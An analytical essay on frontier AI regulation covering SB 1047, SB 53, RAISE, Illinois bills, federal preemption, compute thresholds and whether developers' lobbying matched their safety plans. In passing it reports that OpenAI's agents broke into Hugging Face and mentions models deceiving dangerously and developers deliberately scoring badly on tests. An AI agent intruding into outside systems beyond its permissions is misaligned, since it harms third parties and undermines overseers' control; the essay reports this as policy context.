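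A developer would not have been liable if a model caused or materially enabled 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or certain autonomous conduct. This protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report. The developer would not have had to publish either document if it foresaw no material difference between the model and one it had already evaluated in a similar manner.

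A developer with a similar protocol could also comply by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by making an evaluation agreement with a federal agency. Lehane had asked California for almost the same arrangement six months earlier. The resemblance helps explain why OpenAI liked the bill, though it does not prove that the company wrote it.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill, which would have left developers liable for intentional and reckless conduct. But recklessness is hard to prove, and Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever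 their state of mind. Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for harm to children.

WIRED reported that Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield. This explanation is hard to accept in full. The shield was the bill's main provision and appeared in the first sentence after the title in its official synopsis. An OpenAI spokesperson had also defended the bill's approach, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. OpenAI may have cared most about the provisions on the EU and federal agencies, but it had endorsed a bill whose purpose was to limit liability.

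### The dispute over preemption

A single federal law could add to the state laws or replace them, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. It would have restricted states without giving developers any federal safety duties.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and trade associations including CCIA and TechNet all supported federal preemption of state laws that year, and Google also called for a light federal framework. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws. Amodei argued in the New York Times in June that it was too blunt while AI was changing so quickly, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. In October he wrote that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic therefore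 objected to removing state laws without an adequate replacement.

The White House continued the effort without Congress in December 2025, with an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with laws it considered onerous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order did not repeal any state law, and Hochul signed RAISE that month. In March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress pass a light federal framework and override existing and future state laws.

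The case for preemption depends partly on how much the state laws differ. Levi and colleagues wrote that Illinois had added to a patchwork of state laws, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine considered the frontier laws of all three states "substantially harmonized". Davis Wright Tremaine is right about who is covered, because a developer can apply the same compute count and revenue figure in each state. The laws still differ on audits, incident deadlines and fines. A developer could meet the different deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, so the remaining burden comes mostly from Illinois' audits, its filing requirement and duplicate paperwork.

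### OpenAI's reverse federalism

In early June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Under its approach, which it called "reverse federalism," states would develop similar rules first and Congress would then adopt them nationally. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the blueprint would write the core of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 into federal law and preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks.

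OpenAI also wanted some duties that the states had not adopted. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The blueprint also supported liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, close to the opposite of what SB 3444 offered.

Khan's main concern was that Congress could preempt state laws immediately, while CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests, especially for loss of control and for AI that improves itself. In the meantime, developers might not face a working law at either the state or federal level. This objection is stronger against the new evaluations than against the rules copied from the states, because Congress could adopt SB 53's publication duties and penalties at once. Congress could also delay preemption until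 CAISI was ready.

The blueprint did not define its threshold. OpenAI promised to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups and researchers, but Khan observed that keeping that promise depended on where Congress set the threshold and who paid for compliance. If Congress copied the state laws as they stand, it would adopt thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. OpenAI did not ask for those figures or propose others.

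Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of their own bill, the Great American AI Act, in the same week. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026) reports that the draft was 269 pages long and that an argument over its preemption measures had begun before he read it.

OpenAI pressed its request more urgently on 9 September, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that materially raised safety standards, but he did not name a bill. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) described the call as a major push for binding rules and noted that OpenAI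 and Anthropic were preparing to go public, which gives them another reason to reassure investors.

Until Congress acted, Lehane wanted states to keep working to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813, which would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously not endorsed some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. OpenAI also supported independent audits in the Massachusetts bill. This was a clear change from 2025, though OpenAI still wanted Congress to eventually turn the state rules into a national standard.

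### Who a national law would cover

Developers have described the scope of a national law in different ways, and OpenAI has been less specific than the states.

| Proposal | Who wrote or signed it | What decides coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Transparency Framework, July 2025 | Anthropic | A combination of compute, compute cost, test performance, revenue and research spending; no fixed figures |
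| Blueprint for a federal framework, June 2026 | OpenAI | Undefined; the state laws it builds on use compute and revenue |
| Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Anthropic | Test results would decide whether the government could block a model |
| Call for national rules, September 2026 | OpenAI | Capability, among "well-resourced" developers; no figure |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | A company's decision to sign |

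Anthropic recommended its 2025 framework to legislators at any level of government, and it would have applied only to the largest developers of the most capable models. Anthropic gave two examples of tests for excluding smaller companies, annual revenue of about $100 million or research or capital spending of about $1 billion a year, and asked start-ups for their views. Two months later California adopted a revenue threshold of $500 million, so Anthropic had been willing to consider a wider law than the one it endorsed. CSIS was surprised that the framework contained no security measures to protect model weights, which most of the other frameworks it compared had.

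By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much stricter regulation. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, it published a framework that Khan compares to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. Under this framework, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Both companies now support compulsory federal evaluation, but OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model whatever CAISI found.

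OpenAI's September phrase "capability-based" recalls the capability threshold that Altman preferred in 2023. But Lehane wanted obligations both to be proportionate to capabilities and risks and to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". A law could identify those laboratories by their compute, spending or revenue. Lehane's essay therefore weighs against using compute alone to set duties, but it is compatible with the state laws' method of choosing which companies have them.

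He added that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. A fixed compute threshold would not distinguish open models from closed ones, and an open model above 10^26 operations would face the same rules in all three states.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

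Because the accord is voluntary, it covers only the companies that signed it, regardless of their compute or revenue. The six signatories include Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, while a developer that trained a larger model than any of them could stay outside. By signing, Google and Meta publicly committed to an outside auditor, although WTTW News lists neither as a supporter of Illinois' audit law.

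The accord did not override the state laws, and the companies could not easily use it to comply with them. Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if the state finds that the document has incident reporting rules at least as strict as its own and requires equivalent independent audits. The accord's promise to hire an auditor is unenforceable, so it is unlikely to qualify.

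## Whether the objections to compute thresholds hold up

Frontier developers have rarely disputed the figure of 10^26 operations, even in letters opposing the laws that use it. Most criticism of the threshold itself has come from Newsom, a researcher at Cohere, investors and trade associations. These critics have argued that a model's size does not determine its risk, that a fixed number soon goes out of date, that training compute misses newer ways of improving models, and that the rules are hard to apply and catch start-ups. Each objection has some merit, but its strength may depend on the law in question.

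### Size and risk

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, made a more technical version of this argument in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She described the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that the thresholds were likely to fail.

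Much of her evidence was that small models had overtaken large ones. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion. Cohere's own Aya 23, also with 8 billion, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years.

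Hooker's comparisons are weaker than they look because they use parameter counts, while the laws count training operations. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10^23. None of Hooker's four models appears on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, so the comparisons provide little evidence about models near the legal thresholds.

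When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. For models whose compute Epoch already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with most errors between 1.1 and 5. The method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, which actually took 1.0 × 10^24. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the model actually took 7.9 × 10^24, below the threshold.

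Training compute predicts general performance well enough to separate a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^26, but not to rank two models whose compute is within a factor of two or three. Epoch left less efficient models out of its comparison, so the real spread is probably wider.

Performance is an even weaker guide to risk than compute is to performance. Hooker pointed out that a threshold treats two models trained with the same number of operations identically, even if only one has had safety training. Heim and Koessler accept that risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

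Newsom's point about specialised models is the strongest part of this objection. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Hooker noted that one of them, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. She also found that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data, because the much higher general threshold would then apply. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology, where data quality matters more and specialised tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models.

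Newsom did not necessarily veto SB 1047 because it covered too little. Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that a lower threshold, or none, would have made Newsom more likely to sign it. Newsom's later signing of SB 53 supports that view, since that bill has the same 10^26 threshold and no duties for smaller models.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker directly. They agreed that her paper identified relevant challenges, but thought it misdescribed the existing rules and overlooked compute's role as a first filter. They also proposed that cruder measures should trigger duties that are cheaper to meet and less final. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler and her co-authors similarly warned against using compute to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

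Biden's executive order followed this principle, because crossing the threshold meant filing reports. SB 53 follows it fairly closely, since its main duties are to publish documents and report incidents. The EU requires more, including cybersecurity and measures to reduce risk, but a provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. SB 1047 did not follow it. The version Newsom vetoed required developers to be able to shut down every covered model and to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and no test result could exempt a model. Newsom's objection to regulating by size was therefore stronger against SB 1047 than against SB 53, which he signed.

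However, the tests that follow a first filter can only correct its mistakes about models above the threshold. They can show that a harmless model needs few safeguards, but nobody has to run them on a dangerous model below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate a smaller model, but California would need new legislation to cover one.

Testing every model's capabilities would avoid this problem, and several critics prefer it. But regulators would have to wait until a developer had trained the model, and proving that a model lacks a capability is difficult. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the test result. These weaknesses matter less if a compute threshold is applied first, because far fewer models then need testing.

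Cohere was also concerned that monitoring the largest future models might divert staff and money from addressing the harms of present ones. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would address biased hiring systems through hiring rules, and copyright through rules for all general-purpose models, as the EU does. Cohere's concern is more serious where a compute-based law is a government's only AI law.

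### How quickly 10^26 goes out of date

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that requirement falls threefold each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^25. If it falls sixfold each year, the figure is 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24. The first model would be far below the American thresholds and just above the European one, while the second would be below all of them. On the cost assumptions used earlier, their compute would cost about $15 million and $4 million, compared with $139 million for the original.

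At the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten in about 25 months, and at the sixfold rate in about 15 months. A threshold that a legislature reviews every few years could therefore be out of date by a factor of ten.

Supporters of compute rules acknowledge this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written by supporters of such rules, says that progress in hardware and software would erode many of them over time. Heim and Koessler add that algorithmic progress sets only the maximum speed at which a threshold should fall. If society becomes better at defending itself, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws, a given capability becomes less dangerous and the threshold can fall more slowly. They would raise the threshold if regulators learned that models just above it were safe.

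Cheaper hardware has a different effect. It lets more companies afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, but it does not make that model more capable. Heim and Koessler thought the EU might have confused the two effects when it listed hardware efficiency among the reasons to update its threshold. A regulator that raised the threshold to exempt these companies would reduce paperwork but accept more risk.

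### How many models pass the thresholds

According to Brookings' explainer on California's law, no model meets the threshold of 10^26 operations. This is almost certainly wrong. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, and rated the estimate as high-precision. Even a third of that would exceed the threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how the number of models above compute thresholds would grow, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* made a similar forecast. The table compares these forecasts with the available counts.

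| Source | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, list of known models | Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain cases | 2 |
| CSIS, from Epoch AI's data | May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, projection | Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (range 10 to 80) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast | End of 2028 | 165 (range 103 to 306) | 81 |
| Epoch AI, projection | 2030 | Not given | 235 (range 61 to 528) |

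The counts are rough. Epoch rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and gave no figure for eight of the models. In 2025 it placed two models above 10^26, Grok 3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4, and it put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. By May 2026 CSIS found GPT-4.5 above the threshold in Epoch's data and did not list Claude Opus 4. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published a figure that would settle whether its model was above the threshold.

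Epoch's projection implied about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, over three times as many as CSIS found. Developers may have trained fewer very large models than Epoch expected, or they may have stopped disclosing enough for their models to be counted. The projections also cover only notable models and do not count post-trained versions separately, so a regulator that counted those versions would have more models to oversee.

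The forecasts matter most in the EU. The AI Office had 38 staff working on AI safety in 2026. If 165 models exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, that would be more than four per staff member at that staffing level. The EU threshold also no longer serves its original purpose of singling out the leading models. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so a threshold of 10^25 captured them. Training Grok 3 took 46 times the threshold, which now covers many models well behind the frontier.

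### Updating the threshold

A regulator can respond to these changes only if the law lets it revise the threshold. The European Commission has that power but has not used it, while in California only the legislature can change the figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which presents compute limits as a way to pause AI development, suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise them.

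Alternatively, a law could adjust the threshold automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it one order of magnitude below the largest training run. With Grok 3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 in mid-2025, and six of the 25 models with an Epoch figure would have exceeded it. This would keep the workload manageable, but a developer's duties would depend on what its rivals had trained, which it might not know when planning its own model.

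Hooker preferred that regulators scrutinise the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. Epoch counted at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 operations by May 2025. If regulators ranked all of those, they would examine between 16 and 32, which is a practical number, and they could group general-purpose and biological models separately. But an index that includes test scores can only rank finished models, so it could not trigger duties during training. A developer might also lower its ranking by deliberately scoring badly on the tests.

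### Reinforcement learning and computation at use

Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good answers, and developers now use it heavily after pre-training. A model can also use more compute when it answers, for instance by reasoning at length or by producing many answers and keeping the best. Producing 100 answers instead of one takes roughly 100 times as much compute, but the model's training compute stays the same.

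The EU and California both count reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, so the objection is too broad when it claims that their laws ignore it. However, an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one used for pre-training, and neither law counts the compute used to run a model. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this matters because, under the older approach, regulators could track the large purchases of chips and energy that pre-training needed and predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

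Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cited research which found that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the upper end of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^26. Hooker concluded that training compute cannot identify the risky models. But Heim and Koessler expected developers to improve large and small models alike, which would leave their ranking much the same. They doubted that such techniques would let a model overtake one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and suggested that regulators set thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future gains.

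Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier in 2025, though OpenAI published neither figure. The estimate does not contradict Heim and Koessler's prediction, because the gap was probably much smaller than the orders of magnitude they had in mind. But a modest gap is enough to put two models on opposite sides of a legal threshold. A developer's best model could fall below 10^26 while an older, weaker one exceeded it. California would then require a transparency report for the older model but not the better one.

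### Covering the company instead of the model

One answer is to regulate the developer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Under such a law, OpenAI would have the same duties for all its models, regardless of which had taken the most compute or how much of the training was reinforcement learning.

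Compute could still help identify which companies to regulate. An earlier version of SB 53 used it this way, covering every foundation model from any developer that met its compute and revenue thresholds. Restoring that rule would deal with the GPT-5 problem without a new threshold.

Company-based rules can miss a small developer's dangerous model, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned. A law that covered large companies and also let a regulator designate individual models would miss fewer such models, but would give the regulator more discretion.

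The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that even without a statutory threshold, courts and regulators applying existing law might treat training compute as a sign of how risky a system is. Companies would then have less warning about which amounts of compute mattered.

### Cost and start-ups

In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the trade coalitions that opposed SB 1047 argued that the cost of training a model was hard to calculate and that the bill would catch start-ups. The first objection was accurate, because cost depends on chip prices and utilisation, but it would seldom have changed which models the bill covered. At hourly rents between $1.80 and $3 and utilisation between 30 and 50 per cent, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs between $100 million and $280 million, so nearly every model that met the bill's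 compute threshold would also have met its $100 million cost threshold.

The objection about start-ups was weaker still, at least for the duties on developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that a rule aimed at the most compute-intensive models automatically exempts smaller developers. The few start-ups that could spend $100 million on a single training run could also afford to write a safety plan.

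The start-up objection is much stronger in the EU, where 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and there is no revenue test. Epoch's list includes models from the start-up Inflection at about 1.0 × 10^25 and two from Mistral at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. Mistral therefore now appears to face the duties that the 2023 compromise had seemed to spare it. Hooker raised a related concern about multilingual models. Each additional language tends to need more compute, so a fixed threshold may burden a multilingual model more than an equally capable one in English. Cohere specialises in multilingual models and had a commercial interest in this point, but the point may still be valid.

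California, New York and Illinois have since replaced cost with revenue in their thresholds, and companies already calculate revenue for their accounts. The trade associations had complained that SB 1047 would cover small companies. A year later, they objected that SB 53's revenue test exempted them. The complaints concern different bills, but no threshold could satisfy both.

The objection about cost applies more strongly to Michigan's pending bill, because its threshold is based only on spending. At 40 per cent utilisation, $5 million, the bill's threshold per model, buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations if chips rent for $2 an hour, but only 2.4 × 10^24 at $3. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could be exempt at $2 and covered at $3.

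## Whether each developer's position matched its safety plan

Critics often accuse AI companies of hypocrisy for publishing safety plans and then opposing laws with similar duties. The accusation can be unfair, because a company may accept a duty and still object to the fines attached to it, or want Congress instead of a state to impose it. Three questions help to tell these cases apart:

- Had the company already promised to do what the law would require?
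- Did it object to the duty itself, or to the regulator, the liability or the level of government?
- Did its reasons stay the same from one law to the next?

SB 1047 is the best bill for a detailed comparison because it had the heaviest duties of the American measures. OpenAI is the best developer to compare because it opposed the whole bill eight months after publishing its Preparedness Framework.

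### SB 1047 and OpenAI's framework, line by line

OpenAI sent its letter against the bill on 21 August 2024, when the December 2023 version of the framework was still in force. The table compares that version with the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as legislators passed it a week later.

| Duty in SB 1047 | What OpenAI's framework promised | Already promised? |
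|---|---|---|
| Write a safety and security protocol (SSP) before training and publish a redacted copy | A published framework | Yes |
| Make the SSP precise enough for outsiders to check compliance | Defined risk levels, but left the tests to a scorecard whose sample results were placeholders | Partly |
| Assess whether the model could cause critical harm before using or releasing it | Tests before, during and after training, including on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Yes |
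| Keep test records that would let others repeat the tests | Outside auditors would reproduce results or review methods | Partly |
| Not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not deploy a model rated above medium after safeguards | Yes for release, partly for in-house use |
| Protect the model from theft and misuse before training begins | Harden security by the time a model reaches high risk | Partly |
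| Be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls | Stop deployment or development if risk is too high; no technical requirement | Partly |
| Make senior staff responsible and review the SSP every year | An advisory group, and monthly reports to leadership and the board | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted report | Independent audits of test results and safeguards, at intervals OpenAI would choose | Partly |
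| Send the Attorney General a signed compliance statement every year | Nothing equivalent | No |
| Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Nothing equivalent | No |
| Let employees report dangers to the state and give them an anonymous internal channel | Nothing equivalent | No |
| Take reasonable care that harm can be traced to the model | Nothing equivalent | No |
| Face court orders, damages and fines for violations | Nothing equivalent | No |

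OpenAI had promised most of what the bill would have required it to do with its models, but almost none of the reporting to the state or legal liability that the bill would have imposed.

OpenAI's framework was stricter than the bill in a few places. OpenAI said it would stop developing a model that remained at critical risk after safeguards, whereas the bill prohibited the use and release of a dangerous model but not its training. OpenAI also tracked persuasion, which the bill did not name.

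The bill was broader than OpenAI's framework in other respects. It would have restricted a company's own use of a dangerous model, for example to write software in-house. OpenAI's limit of medium risk did not apply to such use, because it covered only deployment, which OpenAI defined as releasing technology "for external impact". The bill also covered smaller disasters. OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to many people, while the bill counted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. This difference probably mattered less in practice, because a model that could attack well-defended targets by itself would rate high under OpenAI's framework and could plausibly do $500 million in damage.

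The framework was also easier to change. OpenAI called it a living document, and the chief executive could make decisions without the advisory group, although the board could reverse them. A developer could also have revised its SSP under SB 1047, but it would have had to publish the new version within 30 days and still take reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

Industry groups mainly attacked parts of the bill that the framework omitted or only partly covered. In a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies objected to liability, checks on cloud customers and "kill switches". They also complained of "unrealistic guarantees", although the final text required only reasonable care.

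### "Already committed to doing"

Senator Wiener responded to OpenAI's letter by saying that SB 1047 "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", namely test for catastrophic risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. OpenAI, at least, had already committed to such testing.

After the final vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office made a broader claim in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, saying that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". For OpenAI, this was true of only about half the duties in the table. The voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 don't cover all the remaining duties, because they concerned testing, safeguards and security and set no deadline for reporting incidents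 to a regulator.

The claim fits SB 53 better. *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, said that SB 53 turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. All four had published safety frameworks by then, and the law's main requirement is that developers publish one and follow it. But the press release also called the duty to report dangerous deception by AI systems a world first, so the companies can't have already promised everything in the law.

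Two former OpenAI employees made the most direct charge of inconsistency. On 22 August 2024, the day after OpenAI's letter, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo told Newsom and the leaders of the legislature that they were disappointed but not surprised by the company's opposition (*Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, 2024). Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Kokotajlo on its policy staff, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They wrote that developers had already "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in their White House and Seoul commitments. The main difference, in their view, was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their promises and hold them accountable if they were not.

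They also pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it. This is the weaker part of their case, because Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency, and someone who wants federal regulation can consistently oppose a state law. Their comparison of the bill with the federal measures OpenAI preferred was stronger. They wrote that those measures did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe.

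The letter also alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures, and had threatened departing employees with the loss of equity worth millions of dollars unless they agreed never to criticise the company. If the first allegation is accurate, OpenAI had already failed to follow a voluntary procedure that nobody outside the company could enforce, which is a better argument for the bill than Altman's change of tone.

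Kokotajlo gave a longer account to Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*, calling the opposition "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He said the plan was for OpenAI and other companies to evaluate the long-term risks, make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and offer the results as a template for legislation. This is the recollection of one former employee who was by then a critic of the company.

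An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk", considered rigorous debate crucial and would keep working with governments. The spokesperson did not address the charge of inconsistency. OpenAI's fullest explanation is still its letter to Wiener.

Some current employees also disagreed with their companies' caution. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in a joint statement that September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They were a small share of the companies' staff, and their statement is not evidence of any company's view, but it suggests that some people with inside knowledge considered the duties workable.

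### OpenAI

OpenAI did not object to the duties it had promised to carry out. Its letter to Wiener said that SB 1047 would slow innovation, but it did not blame any particular duty or mention third-party evaluations or incident reporting. The letter therefore does not support the Future of Life Institute's report that OpenAI opposed the bill because such requirements would hinder innovation. That position would have conflicted with OpenAI's own framework, which promised the same kind of independent checks.

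Wiener overstated OpenAI's agreement with the bill. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), he said the company acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Jason Kwon, who signed the letter, supported the bill's goal and the intent behind some of its provisions, but did not concede that OpenAI could implement them. He wrote that the voluntary commitments "reinforced our existing practices", so the cost of testing was probably not why OpenAI opposed the bill.

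Kwon objected to regulation by a state rather than the federal government, so OpenAI's consistency depends on whether it later sought federal rules. Altman had wanted a federal licensing agency in 2023, and Kwon still wanted federal regulation a year later. In February 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for its AI Action Plan, which gave OpenAI a chance to ask for federal duties like those it had told California to leave to the federal government. In March OpenAI instead proposed a voluntary partnership and relief from state laws. The administration would probably have refused compulsory rules, but OpenAI could still have asked for them. In June Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly proposed a federal transparency standard under the same administration.

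By 2026 OpenAI had accepted Wiener's 2024 argument that states should act while Congress did not. It supported Illinois' SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it also asked California to require developers to monitor their models during training and evaluation. SB 1047 might have addressed some of the same risks. It defined safety incidents to include a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would have met that condition.

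OpenAI explained the change by citing the recent jump in capabilities. That is a legitimate reason to change position, but it doesn't explain the company's 2025 proposals, when it wanted neither binding state rules nor binding federal ones. Its opposition to SB 1047 therefore counts as a mismatch, because OpenAI had already promised about half of the bill's duties and then did not ask for the federal regulation it had said should replace the bill.

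Laws have also started to influence company safety plans. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework lists "frontier safety laws in relevant jurisdictions" among the things that inform its approach. Kokotajlo had expected influence in the other direction, with company plans shaping the laws.

### Anthropic and the argument from immature methods

Anthropic had a better defence for resisting parts of SB 1047. A company can think a practice is right for itself but unfit for law, because it can correct its own plan within weeks, while a legislature may take a year or more to correct a statute. If nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work, a law that prescribes them may force every company to make the same mistake.

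In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic called plans like its own "wet clay" and warned that rules written too early could lock the industry into poor practices. As an example, it said the bill expected developers to describe their tests in reproducible detail before training began, even though a training run can last several months and a developer may have better tests by the end.

This defence covers rules about the content of a safety plan, but not duties to have a plan, publish it or tell the truth about it, all of which Anthropic accepted. It was also stronger against the June 2024 version of SB 1047 than against the final one, which let developers choose their tests and made the state's guidance on preventing harm non-binding, though audits would still have followed binding rules. SB 53 met the objection more fully. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does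 not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans and requires companies to explain what they do.

Immature methods are also a reason to doubt the voluntary plans. If tests are too unreliable for a law, a company may not know when it has reached the dangerous level at which it promised to stop. The immaturity of the methods justifies leaving room for experiments, but it gives the public little reassurance in the meantime.

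If immature methods were the main obstacle, companies should have revised their plans as they learned more and accepted firmer rules as the methods improved. Some revisions fit this defence, such as OpenAI's 2025 update to its framework, which it made partly because reasoning models were gaining capabilities with less training.

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Its new exception applies when it has no significant lead over a competitor, so it concerns competition rather than the quality of the tests. In 2025, OpenAI made a similar exception, saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* limited that exception by requiring that the change not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

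Anthropic had warned of this kind of pressure when it endorsed SB 53, and its own retreat supports the warning. But the remedy it proposed in 2024 would not have prevented the retreat, because each company could have rewritten its plan freely and faced liability only after a catastrophe. SB 53 doesn't prevent such changes either. SB 1047 as passed would not have preserved the pause, since it did not prohibit training, but it would have kept a minimum standard for releases whatever competitors did. Even that standard could have weakened if all the leading companies had weakened their SSPs together, because courts would have considered how each developer's SSP compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models.

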